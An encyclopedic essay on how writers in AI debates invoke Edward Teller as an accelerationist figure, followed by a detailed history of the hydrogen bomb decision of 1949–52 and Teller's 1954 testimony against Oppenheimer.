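# Edward Teller as the model of the accelerationist scientist in AI debates

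## Who Teller was and how AI commentators use him

Edward Teller (1908–2003) was a Hungarian-American theoretical physicist, best known for helping invent the hydrogen bomb and for his long public advocacy of nuclear weapons and nuclear technology. In debates about artificial intelligence, a few writers use him as a symbol, some of the reckless scientist and others of the far-sighted one. Writers on AI use his colleague J. Robert Oppenheimer as a symbol much more often.

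### Career

Teller grew up in Budapest, took his doctorate under Werner Heisenberg at Leipzig in 1930, left Germany after Hitler came to power and moved to the United States in 1935. He had a solid reputation before he worked on weapons, and several effects in molecular and nuclear physics are named after him. In 1943 he joined Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, which worked by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller was already more interested in fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and in a much larger bomb that would use a fission explosion to ignite fusion fuel. Physicists called it the "Super". His superiors wanted him to work on other problems, but according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, Oppenheimer eventually let him work on what he wanted.

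The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and Teller pressed for a crash programme to build the Super. The General Advisory Committee (GAC), a panel of scientists reporting to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran American nuclear weapons, advised against one. President Truman sided with the advocates in January 1950. Teller's first design, the "classical Super", did not work. In 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses and ignites separate fusion fuel. A second weapons laboratory opened at Livermore, California, at Teller's urging, a few weeks before the first full test in November 1952.

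In 1954 Teller testified against Oppenheimer at the AEC hearing that ended Oppenheimer's career in government, and many physicists never forgave him. He directed Livermore from 1958 to 1960 and promoted Project Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas. In the 1980s he took up missile defence. In the interview *Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Rhodes describes President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the 1983 plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, as "sort of a dream of Edward Teller".

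Commentators usually contrast Teller with two other physicists, Oppenheimer and Leo Szilard. Oppenheimer took charge of Los Alamos at thirty-eight and chaired the GAC when it opposed the crash programme. He then faced charges of disloyalty, which *Oppenheimer Investigated* (Erwin, 1994) treats as groundless, and lost his influence in Washington. Szilard, a Hungarian like Teller, first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and helped start the American bomb project. The CERN Courier recounts that by the end of the war he was among the scientists telling policymakers that the secret of the bomb could not be kept and that fissionable materials needed international control.

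### The word "accelerationist"

Accelerationists believe people should develop a powerful technology faster and with fewer restraints. The word spread in AI circles around November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* gives the popular reading of that dispute. On this reading, effective altruists, whose movement has a strong interest in catastrophic risk, wanted to slow the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. Accelerationists wanted "to push the pedal to the metal". Altman leaned towards the accelerationists, who won the dispute, according to this account.

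Calling Teller an accelerationist therefore describes a man of 1949 with a word from a debate some seventy years later. The word also implies both wanting a technology sooner and wanting fewer checks on it, though a person can want one without the other. Teller clearly wanted the hydrogen bomb sooner. Whether he also wanted fewer checks has to be established from evidence, and the answer may differ between episodes of his life.

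### Where Teller appears in writing about AI

In the earliest prominent use, Teller resembles a present-day AI safety researcher more than an accelerationist. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the journalist Jacob Stern (2023) reviewed for *The Atlantic* the comparisons people were then making with AI, and judged the technology "beyond comparison". His article, *AI Is Like … Nuclear Weapons?*, describes Teller as the physicist who warned his colleagues in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

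In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the American government would end up running the project. He claimed that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. He wrote that these people might prove a footnote, or might go down in history "like Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller" (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He grouped the three men as people who saw nuclear weapons coming early, and drew no contrast between them, although they came to disagree bitterly about what to do with those weapons.

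Aschenbrenner returns to the subject at the start of his chapter on superintelligence, in a passage headed "The Bomb and The Super". Hundreds of bombers dropped thousands of tons of conventional explosives on Tokyo in 1945. Later that year, a single bomb did comparable damage to Hiroshima. Seven years after that, "Teller's hydrogen bomb" multiplied the yield (the energy of the explosion) by about a thousand again. In his account, the atomic bomb made a bombing campaign more efficient, while the hydrogen bomb could annihilate a country. He expects superintelligence to differ from AGI in the same way. Once AI systems can do AI research, perhaps a hundred million of them working around the clock could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. A footnote, which credits Daniel Ellsberg's book on nuclear planning, warns that many of the perversities of the Cold War arose because the military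 replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without changing its war plans.

Aschenbrenner's comparison conveys scale well enough, but as history it leaves out most of what happened between 1945 and 1952. Teller's original design for the hydrogen bomb failed and the programme needed a new idea, whereas Aschenbrenner says his forecast only needs existing trends to speed up. The comparison also skips the argument over whether to build the weapon, in which Teller's conduct mattered, and uses Teller's name only to refer to the bomb.

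Teller is a villain, of an obsolete kind, for Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data-analytics company Palantir. Thiel believes that technological progress stalled around 1970 because Western societies came to prize peace and safety, and he has worked this into a theory about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition comes to power before the end of the world. In a June 2025 interview that The Nation (2025) quoted, he said that in the seventeenth century he could imagine "a Dr. Strangelove, Edward Teller-type person taking over the world". In our own world he thought the climate activist Greta Thunberg a far likelier candidate. (Dr. Strangelove is the deranged weapons adviser in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, and many viewers have taken him for a caricature of Teller. What either is doing in the seventeenth century Thiel did not explain.)

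By September 2025, when Thiel gave a series of private lectures in San Francisco, he was applying the theory to AI. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* reports from the leaked recordings that he again named Strangelove as the menace of earlier centuries and "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" as the menace of this one. His examples were Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for some twenty years that advanced AI could escape human control, and whose institute Thiel himself began funding in 2005. Teller's name does not appear in that quotation, or in the account Lichtenberg (2026) gives, in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, of the essay Thiel published with Sam Wolfe the following summer, which casts AI safety researchers as the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires". The explicit comparison therefore rests on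 one remark in one interview, and Thiel does not defend Teller there. He grants that such a man was once the thing to fear, then says the danger now comes from the other side. That suits an argument against AI regulation, and Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist looks very much like everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments.

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the same company, Palantir, admires Teller. His essay *Our Freedom or Their Tyranny*, published at the end of 2025, opens with two paragraphs warning that the Chinese probably won't attack but may advance so fast in science that they "conquer us without fighting". Sankar then reveals that the words are Teller's, from 1957, just after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, and that he has put "China" where Teller spoke of Russia. He calls Teller one of the century's great "heretical heroes". He wants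 Americans to mobilise for a technological race in which AI is one of the main areas, and he praises the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

Sankar's essay is the fullest use of Teller in the AI debate and the only one that takes up something Teller argued. It is also where Teller comes closest to being an accelerationist in the modern sense, since he asked his listeners to use their freedom "in the direction of accelerated progress". But Sankar says little about Teller himself. He doesn't explain what Teller's heresy was, and he mentions neither Oppenheimer nor the hearing. He also writes that Teller helped lead the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, but Teller was one of many theorists at Los Alamos and often a reluctant one.

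The 1957 warning is also ambiguous evidence. Sankar himself says that the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one and that Soviet science proved uncompetitive. The defeat Teller feared never came, and Sankar credits the American mobilisation that followed. A sceptic could say that Teller had overrated the Soviet Union from the start, and the essay offers no way to tell which explanation is right.

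Some readers of Rhodes have also looked for lessons about AI, but they make little use of Teller. Roberto Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why people at AI laboratories keep working on something they think might destroy civilisation, and searches Rhodes's book on the atomic bomb for precedents. He lists Teller first among the scientists who kept building, but draws on others to explain their reasons. He cites Niels Bohr and Oppenheimer for the idea that discoveries come whether or not anyone wants them. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, wrote in 1940 that such a bomb could hardly be used without killing large numbers of civilians, but that Britain should have it too because Germany might be making one. James Chadwick concluded in 1941 that the bomb was inevitable and said that he took sleeping pills every night for the next twenty-eight years.

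*Notes on Dark Sun* recommends the story of the hydrogen bomb over that of the atomic bomb to anyone thinking about AI now. Physicists had already made a powerful new technology and were scaling it up. Their country was racing a communist rival, secrets leaked from the leading laboratory, and computing power was a bottleneck. The post expresses surprise at how small a part Teller plays in Rhodes's book, and finds him "childish and petty" when he does appear. It also says that people who build AI ought to think hard about what their work will do to society, citing Oppenheimer's remark that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and argue about its use afterwards.

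Teller's grandson Astro Teller, who runs X, the experimental division of Google's parent company Alphabet, has drawn a milder lesson. Freethink presents the family's history as an example of how hard it is to steer inventions towards good ends, and credits Edward Teller with seeing that nuclear energy could power cities. The lesson is about technology in general more than about AI.

Critics of the AI industry have good reason to call a particular executive or company today's Teller, but it is hard to find any who have done so in print. The biographies make the comparison easy to construct, but commentators have made only parts of it.

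### Oppenheimer as the usual reference

When people in AI compare themselves to a physicist, they usually choose Oppenheimer, partly because of Christopher Nolan's 2023 film. Commentators also invoked him in 2026 when discussing the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

A talk by the physicist Michael Nielsen shows how completely Teller can drop out. Nielsen spoke in August 2023 before a private screening of the film, to an audience with many AI workers in it. He had recently met a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about fifty per cent, and who explained that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, offered four "caricatures" from the Manhattan Project as models for people in that position:

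- Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, out of what Nielsen takes for real moral concern and terrible judgment.
- Robert Wilson, who joined because of the Nazis, half considered leaving when Germany surrendered, stayed, and regretted it.
- Oppenheimer, whose fear of the Nazis mixed with ambition, and whose later statements strike Nielsen as strained self-justification.
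- Joseph Rotblat, who left once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb, and later founded the Pugwash Conferences on arms control.

Teller is not on Nielsen's list, perhaps partly because his most contested choices came after the war. The scope of Nielsen's question probably matters more. He asked what people can do if they work on a technology and fear it, and he expressly set aside people who think safety is a minor problem. Teller fits neither group neatly. He took the hydrogen bomb's power as seriously as anyone and concluded that his own side must have it first. Many people in AI reason the same way about China, and Nielsen's list includes no counterpart for them.

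AI commentators can discuss the hydrogen bomb without bringing in Teller, its chief promoter. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, a later talk about superintelligence, opens with the 1954 Castle Bravo test, whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Nielsen's lesson starts from what a team of experts had failed to understand about their own device, and doesn't depend on casting anyone as a villain.

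### Objections to nuclear analogies

All of these comparisons depend on a larger one, between AI and nuclear weapons, which many people reject. One objection, noted by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2024), is that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or knowledge that advanced AI requires. Firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, and governments built two. The *Bulletin* therefore argued that today's policymakers can hope for only a fraction of the success in containing AI that their predecessors had with nuclear weapons.

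Others object to how the nuclear analogy presents the harms of AI. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security, calls equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack "a misleadingly simple analogy", and warns that it could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, follows the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton in listing harms with no nuclear counterpart: floods of disinformation, deeper polarisation, mass unemployment, and AI systems that take decisions out of human hands because power is useful for almost any goal. Moratto (2026), in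 *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, doubts that a balance of power will ever make AI competition level off.

Defenders of the analogy mostly respond by making narrower claims for it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) studied the development of the atomic bomb for lessons about "similarly important technologies". He examined which scientific, engineering and political conditions a country had to meet, how much labour and money the work took, and how well secrecy held in the different national programmes. One can learn from that history without believing that AI is physically like a bomb. Tallarita concedes that history won't repeat itself exactly, but thinks the bomb may be the only precedent for the state of mind of people who build what they fear. The critics also keep part of the comparison. CISAC's full title describes the AI threat as "more like nuclear winter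 than nuclear war", which replaces one nuclear analogy with another.

The objections are strongest against claims that AI will behave like a weapon, or that treaties that worked for weapons will also work for AI. A comparison between people can still hold when the technologies they build are very different. But the point about governments and firms does apply to Teller. He had to persuade a president, a few senators and some generals, because nobody else could order a hydrogen bomb, whereas an AI company can go ahead with its investors' money.

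### Five claims to test

None of the commentators sets out a full case against Teller. The five claims below are this report's own analysis, based on his critics' usual objections and on what the accelerationist type would require. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. Sankar, for instance, could accept the first and consider it a merit.

1. He overrode expert advice to stop. The government's own scientific advisers recommended against the Super in 1949, and Teller worked to get them overruled.
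2. He helped remove a colleague who urged restraint. This is the charge about Oppenheimer and the 1954 hearing.
3. He denied scientists a say in how their work is used. The evidence begins in 1945, with his response to Szilard's petition about the use of the bomb on Japan.
4. He discounted danger. Thiel's coupling of him with Strangelove assumes something of the kind, while the 1942 scene in Stern's article points the other way.
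5. He promised more than the technology could do. Missile defence is the usual example, and Plowshare is another candidate.

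## The hydrogen bomb, 1942 to 1952

Teller had been working on the hydrogen bomb on and off since 1942, but the charge that he overrode expert advice rests on a few months in the winter of 1949–50. In 1942 he also raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could set fire to the air. It cannot, because heat is lost as radiation, the same effect that made his first hydrogen bomb design unworkable.

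### The Super and the atmosphere

The idea for the bomb came from Enrico Fermi, who suggested to Teller at Columbia University in 1941 that a fission explosion might ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that occurs in ordinary water. Fermi built the first nuclear reactor the following year. According to *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012), a history of a Moscow institute, the scheme was to fill a long tube with liquid deuterium and explode an atomic bomb at one end, sending a wave of burning fuel down the tube. The tube could be any length, so the bomb's power would have no limit.

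In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb, and Teller steered the talk towards fusion. Emil Konopinski, one of the group, proposed adding tritium, a form of hydrogen heavier than deuterium. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) treats this as the next major step after Fermi's suggestion, because a mixture of deuterium and tritium ignites more easily than deuterium alone. In *Edward Teller* (2007), a memoir that relies on Teller's own recollections, the physicist Freeman Dyson writes that the group thought a fission bomb could probably ignite a hydrogen bomb. Teller then found reasons why it wouldn't, and became absorbed in the problem.

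He also asked the group whether an atomic bomb, if it could ignite deuterium, could ignite the nitrogen in the air. Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train east to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, soon to head the theoretical division at Los Alamos, estimated the reaction and found it "just incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview that the journalist John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Teller "was very quickly convinced". He also praised Teller for later giving the problem to Konopinski, who worked it out much more thoroughly.

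Konopinski, Teller and their colleague Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument against atmospheric ignition in August 1946, a year after the first atomic test. Fusion can spread through the air only if it gives each newly heated region more energy than the region loses. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains how the three men calculated this balance. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, fast fragments carry off the energy and heat nearby nuclei, which pass some of the heat to electrons. The electrons emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. At every temperature the three men considered, the air lost energy faster than fusion could supply it.

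They reached this result after deliberately exaggerating the danger. They assumed, for instance, that every sufficiently energetic collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction, and that every reaction released the largest possible amount of energy. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", fell to a minimum of about 1.6 as the temperature rose.

The margin is wider than a factor of 1.6 suggests, because that factor applies at more than a hundred billion degrees and a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million. The hot region would also have to be about 57 metres in radius, or the fragments would escape before sharing their energy. Heating that much air would take a bomb with a volume of over a thousand cubic metres, and even then the electrons would lose further energy in collisions with light. The three men still asked for more work, since the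 argument was complicated and they had few measurements. Physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the measurements in the 1950s and found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than the report had assumed.

The often-quoted odds of three in a million for this catastrophe come from the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that Compton said he had let the first test go ahead because the risk was slightly below that figure. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up.

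In the episode that Stern and other writers on AI often recall, Teller raised a danger, had a colleague calculate it and accepted the answer. This is some evidence against the charge that he discounted danger, but only for dangers that physicists could calculate. In October 1945 he assured Fermi that the Super could not ignite the atmosphere either, and added that its danger lay "in human behavior", which was the subject of the 1949 argument.

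### The debate of 1949

When Teller left Los Alamos for the University of Chicago in 1946, the Super was only a sketch, and no computer could yet show whether it would work. Dyson met him in Chicago in March 1949 and found him an ardent supporter of world government. Dyson had also heard that Teller was perfecting "fiendish engines of destruction", and he wrote home that "no man is so dangerous as an idealist". Teller was back at Los Alamos by June.

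The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that this would take four or five years, and it took four years and six weeks, but nearly everyone in Washington was astonished. The fullest account cited here of what followed is *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a 1975 article by the physicist Herbert York. It sides with the GAC, although York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory.

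Los Alamos proposed a six-day week, more theorists and faster work on fission weapons. Teller wanted the Super, as did Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley; Lawrence's colleagues Luis Alvarez and Wendell Latimer; and Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the joint committee on atomic energy, supported them in Congress. York describes a concerted effort to win over the whole government as quickly as possible.

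The AEC asked the GAC for advice, and eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. The General Advisory Committee (1949) asked the AEC to study how to produce more fissionable material, wanted more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and supported research on "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. But no member would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super.

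The committee thought that only a full test, not theory, could show whether a given design would work, and that it might take many tests to find a good design or establish that none existed. It also thought the bomb would almost certainly need tritium, which reactors would have to make. Yet the members gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. York stresses this estimate because Oppenheimer's critics later accused him of making the prospects look worse than they were.

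The committee also doubted the Super's strategic value. A Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but devastate only 20 to 100 times the area, so the committee couldn't tell whether it would destroy more per dollar than existing fission bombs. It thought smaller versions would make no economic sense. If the Soviet Union built and used a Super, the large American stock of atomic bombs would serve about as well for retaliation as a Super would. The majority added that building one would not deter the Russians and would turn world opinion against the United States.

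The moral objection was that nobody could use such a weapon only against military targets. Using it would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians", and the majority thought it might become a weapon of genocide. They also feared that radioactivity from even a few explosions could have worldwide effects.

All eight agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment, but they disagreed about what the country should promise. James Conant, the president of Harvard, drafted the majority's statement, which Oppenheimer and four others signed. They believed that "a super bomb should never be produced", and they wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally as an example to the world. Fermi, who had given Teller the idea, wrote a separate statement with Isidor Rabi. They condemned the weapon more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but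 made a more conditional proposal. They wanted the president to declare the weapon wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought that if another country cheated, physical detection would probably reveal its work by the time it came to a test.

The advocates replied that the Russians would get the bomb sooner or later, so giving it up meant choosing to become a second-class power at best and surrendering at worst. They saw no moral difference between the Super and any other weapon, and some thought it immoral to leave Americans without it. The argument was also personal for Teller, who had left Germany when Hitler took power. Dyson writes that Teller saw America as the last refuge for himself and the civilisation he cherished.

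The two sides disagreed more about the Soviet Union than about physics. The majority accepted that the Russians might build a hydrogen bomb, but thought it "by no means certain" that they would do so within a decade, and did not think a Soviet bomb would be decisive. Teller and his allies thought it would be.

In November the Atomic Energy Commission (1949) told President Truman that the question "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission". Its chairman, David Lilienthal, and most of the other commissioners leaned towards the GAC's view. When the committee met again in early December, Oppenheimer reported that no member wished to change his view. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

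### The failure of the classical Super and the new design

Truman had in effect backed a weapon that nobody knew how to build, and Teller knew this. Soon after the announcement, he wrote from Los Alamos to the physicist Maria Mayer, asking for help in a situation where "only the crazy ones keep going".

In 1950, Ulam and a colleague, Cornelius Everett, calculated by hand that ignition would take far more tritium than Teller had allowed for. Ulam and Fermi then calculated that even if the deuterium ignited, the burning would probably die out. Calculations on electronic computers later that year confirmed that the design would not work. The physicist George Gamow drew a cartoon of Teller trying to light a wet rock with a match.

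Deuterium has to reach tens of millions of degrees before it yields useful energy, but at such temperatures its electrons radiate energy away. *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a British physicist, cites notes from 1945 that show Fermi already weighing the energy from deuterium fusion against this loss. Teller planned to burn the fuel at low density, so that the radiation would escape and the deuterium would become much hotter than the radiation. The computer calculations showed that the deuterium could not get that much hotter because it lost energy too fast, as the nitrogen in the air would have done.

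The new design of early 1951 instead traps the radiation and squeezes the fuel to a high density. The energy that radiation holds in a given volume depends only on the temperature, whereas squeezing packs more fuel into the same volume. Radiation therefore takes a smaller share of the energy in strongly compressed deuterium, and the fuel can burn with the radiation still inside it. To compress the fuel, the designers put it and the fission bomb in separate parts of one casing. X-rays from the fission explosion reach the fusion fuel and compress it before the blast can tear it apart, and the compressed fuel then ignites.

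Credit for the Teller-Ulam design is still disputed, partly because many of the documents remain secret. Teller and Ulam signed a joint classified report on 9 March 1951. In one common version, Ulam proposed using shock waves from one explosion to compress a separate body of fuel, and Teller saw that radiation would compress it better. The weapon designer Ted Taylor divided the credit roughly this way. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos after the war and disliked Teller, thought Teller would have got no further without Ulam. According to Dyson, both men reached a similar arrangement at the same time. Bethe, who had no reason to flatter Teller, called the invention a "stroke of genius" in 1954 and still credited Teller with it in 1997.

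Teller's own accounts of Ulam's contribution are hard to reconcile. In 1955, with Fermi's encouragement, he published *The Work of Many People*, an article that shared out the credit. In his memoirs he described it as a white lie, and in 1999 he told an interviewer, "I contributed; Ulam did not." People's judgments about who deserves the credit tend to follow their opinion of Teller. If Ulam did supply the first step, he rescued the programme after helping to show that Teller's earlier design was hopeless.

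The timing of the discovery favours Teller more than the original design does. Just over thirteen months passed between Truman's announcement and the joint report. According to York, the idea came while Teller and Ulam were completing calculations for a test called George, which Los Alamos had added in response to the Soviet bomb. A slower programme might not have had such a test to prepare. But Bethe wrote in 1952 that the discovery had been unpredictable and "largely accidental". If he was right, Teller cannot take credit for having foreseen it.

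The new design also changed the advisers' minds. In June 1951 the GAC, still chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended going ahead. The physicist Kip Thorne writes in *John Archibald Wheeler* (2019) that early computer results from Wheeler's group at Princeton helped persuade the committee. Oppenheimer called this design "technically sweet". Many who had hoped the bomb was impossible now expected both countries to build it.

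The claim that Teller overrode expert advice is therefore partly true. He worked hard to defeat a unanimous recommendation from the government's General Advisory Committee (GAC), and the design he was promoting failed. But experts outside the committee were divided, and the leading physicists Lawrence, Alvarez and Wheeler supported the programme. The bomb's later success did not refute the GAC, which had expected a determined effort to succeed within five years and objected mainly to having the weapon at all.

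### Mike and Livermore

Los Alamos tested the Teller–Ulam design on 1 November 1952 at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. The device, code-named Mike, yielded 10.4 megatons, several hundred times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. It was hardly usable as a weapon because it weighed about 80 tons, much of that in the refrigeration plant that kept its deuterium liquid. Wheeler's group had predicted its yield to within 30 per cent on a computer with less than three kilobytes of memory.

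Teller had already left Los Alamos, returning to Chicago in 1951 after quarrelling with the director, Norris Bradbury, who gave the job of building Mike, the first hydrogen bomb, to someone else. In 1952 he moved to the new laboratory that Lawrence was organising at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos. Livermore contributed nothing essential to Mike, but it soon caught up with Los Alamos in weapons design. Dyson calls Livermore the more adventurous of the two and says that more of its bombs failed when tested, which Teller regarded as "a badge of honor". The laboratory later gave Teller a base for his other projects.

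### Would waiting have been dangerous?

Teller was right that the Soviet Union was not waiting for an American decision on the hydrogen bomb. According to York, both countries began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950. Soviet physicists had their own version of the classical Super, called the "Tube", but shelved the calculations until they had an atomic bomb to ignite it. Andrei Sakharov and Vitaly Ginzburg had worked out another design, with alternating layers of fission and fusion fuel, before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

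| Date | Test | Yield | Type of device |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10.4 megatons | First full Teller–Ulam device, too bulky to use |
| November 1952 | King (US) | 500 kilotons | Very large fission bomb |
| August 1953 | "Joe 4" (USSR) | About 400 kilotons | Layered design, with most of the energy from fission |
| March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Teller–Ulam bomb that could be adapted for aircraft |
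| November 1955 | RDS-37 (USSR) | 1.6 megatons | First Soviet bomb of the Teller–Ulam type |

The Soviet Union first tested a true counterpart to Mike in 1955, three years after the Americans. Its 1953 bomb does not prove that the race was close. An aircraft could have carried that bomb, unlike Mike, but it was no more powerful than King, which used no fusion, and Soviet designers calculated that its layered scheme could reach a megaton at best. Still, the 1955 test came only six years after the GAC's majority had doubted that the Russians would succeed within ten.

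York asks what would have happened if Truman had followed the GAC and the Russians had gone ahead anyway. In the case he considers most likely, Soviet scientists would not have learned from Mike that a much better design existed, or perhaps found clues in its fallout, and would have tested a multi-megaton bomb only after the Americans had. In his worst plausible case, they would have succeeded in November 1955, as they really did. But the 1953 Soviet test would have set off an American crash programme with better computers, data from boosting experiments and wide political support. York thinks this programme would have tested a device like Mike between September 1955 and April 1956. He argues that in either case the American stockpile of fission bombs, with King for the largest targets, would have kept the country safe. He puts the chance that Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have agreed to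 do without the weapon at much less than even, but thinks it was worth the risk.

Much of York's argument depends on hindsight, since nobody in Washington knew in January 1950 how far the Soviet programme had got. York also assumes that American scientists would have found the crucial idea on schedule, which is hard to reconcile with Bethe's view that its discovery was largely an accident. Britain, China and France all found it later, but they knew that a solution existed. Mike's fallout probably helped the Russians less than York supposed. Yuli Khariton, one of the leading Soviet designers, later said that Soviet fallout research was too poorly organised at the time to produce useful results. Sakharov doubted that American restraint would have achieved anything, and wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness. His view undermines the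 GAC's hope of leading by example more than it undermines York's argument, because York assumes in both his cases that the Russians would have gone ahead.

These objections weaken York's dates more than his argument about the stockpile. A country needs years after its first successful test to build a large number of weapons, and in the early 1950s the United States could produce far more than the Soviet Union could. Even if the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb a year or two before the United States, it would still have faced a large arsenal of atomic bombs, some powerful enough to wreck a city. Teller's side had warned that holding back might amount to surrender, but it is hard to see how a delay of that length could have led to one.

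## The 1954 testimony and Teller's view of scientists' duties

Oppenheimer lost the argument over the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 but kept advising the government. Four years later, his advice against the bomb became evidence in a security case, and Teller was the best-known scientist to testify against him.

### The case against Oppenheimer

In November 1953 William Borden, a former chief of staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secret information. Shortly before Christmas Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, told Oppenheimer that he could quietly give up his consultant's contract or contest the charges before a board. Oppenheimer had a day to decide and chose to contest them. In his abridged edition of the transcript, *In the Matter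 of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Polenberg (2002) argues that the administration worried less about Oppenheimer than about what Senator Joseph McCarthy would do if it left Oppenheimer alone.

By the Nuclear Museum's count, 23 of the 24 charges against Oppenheimer concerned Communist associations, including donations, subscriptions, and ties to his brother and former fiancée. The most damaging involved Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had passed on an approach from Soviet intelligence during the war. Oppenheimer told Army security officers about the approach in 1943 but gave them a false story, as he admitted at the hearing. The last charge was that he had altered his estimates of whether the hydrogen bomb would work, opposed its development, and declined to cooperate even after Truman decided to pursue it. The AEC was thus treating advice it had requested as a possible reason to deny him access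 to its secrets.

The hearing took place behind closed doors from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president, chaired the three-man board, and Roger Robb was counsel for the AEC. Robb ran what was officially an inquiry like a prosecution and refused to name his witnesses in advance. The FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's telephone, including his calls with his lawyers. The historian Gregg Herken, author of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, cites FBI memoranda in his *Notes for Chapter Seventeen* in which Strauss calls the taps "most helpful", because the AEC learned from them what Oppenheimer was planning.

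*Seven Hours of Reminiscences* (Teller, 1983) describes Strauss returning from the White House in December 1953, appalled at Eisenhower's order and hoping the president would reverse it. Strauss may have felt that way that day, or wished to appear so, but by April he was asking the FBI to continue its wiretaps and meeting witnesses hostile to Oppenheimer before they testified.

### What Teller told the board

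Teller had complained about Oppenheimer long before the hearing. In 1952 he told FBI agents that Oppenheimer had delayed the hydrogen bomb and should leave the GAC. On 15 March 1954 he told Robb and an AEC security officer that Oppenheimer should "never have any more influence", but he hoped Oppenheimer would not lose his clearance "for a mere mistake of judgment". *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) reports that a few days before testifying, Teller told an AEC official that the security charges were "not tenable".

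On the evening before his testimony, Teller saw Strauss and then Robb, who showed him the passage in which Oppenheimer admitted telling a false story about Chevalier. "Oppenheimer lied to me," Teller said. Back at his hotel, he told John Wheeler his worries about Oppenheimer's character. Hans and Rose Bethe begged him not to testify for the prosecution. He complained to them about Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb and to work on reactors. He told none of the three that he had just been with Robb. Hans Bethe later called his talk with Teller "the most unpleasant conversation of my whole life".

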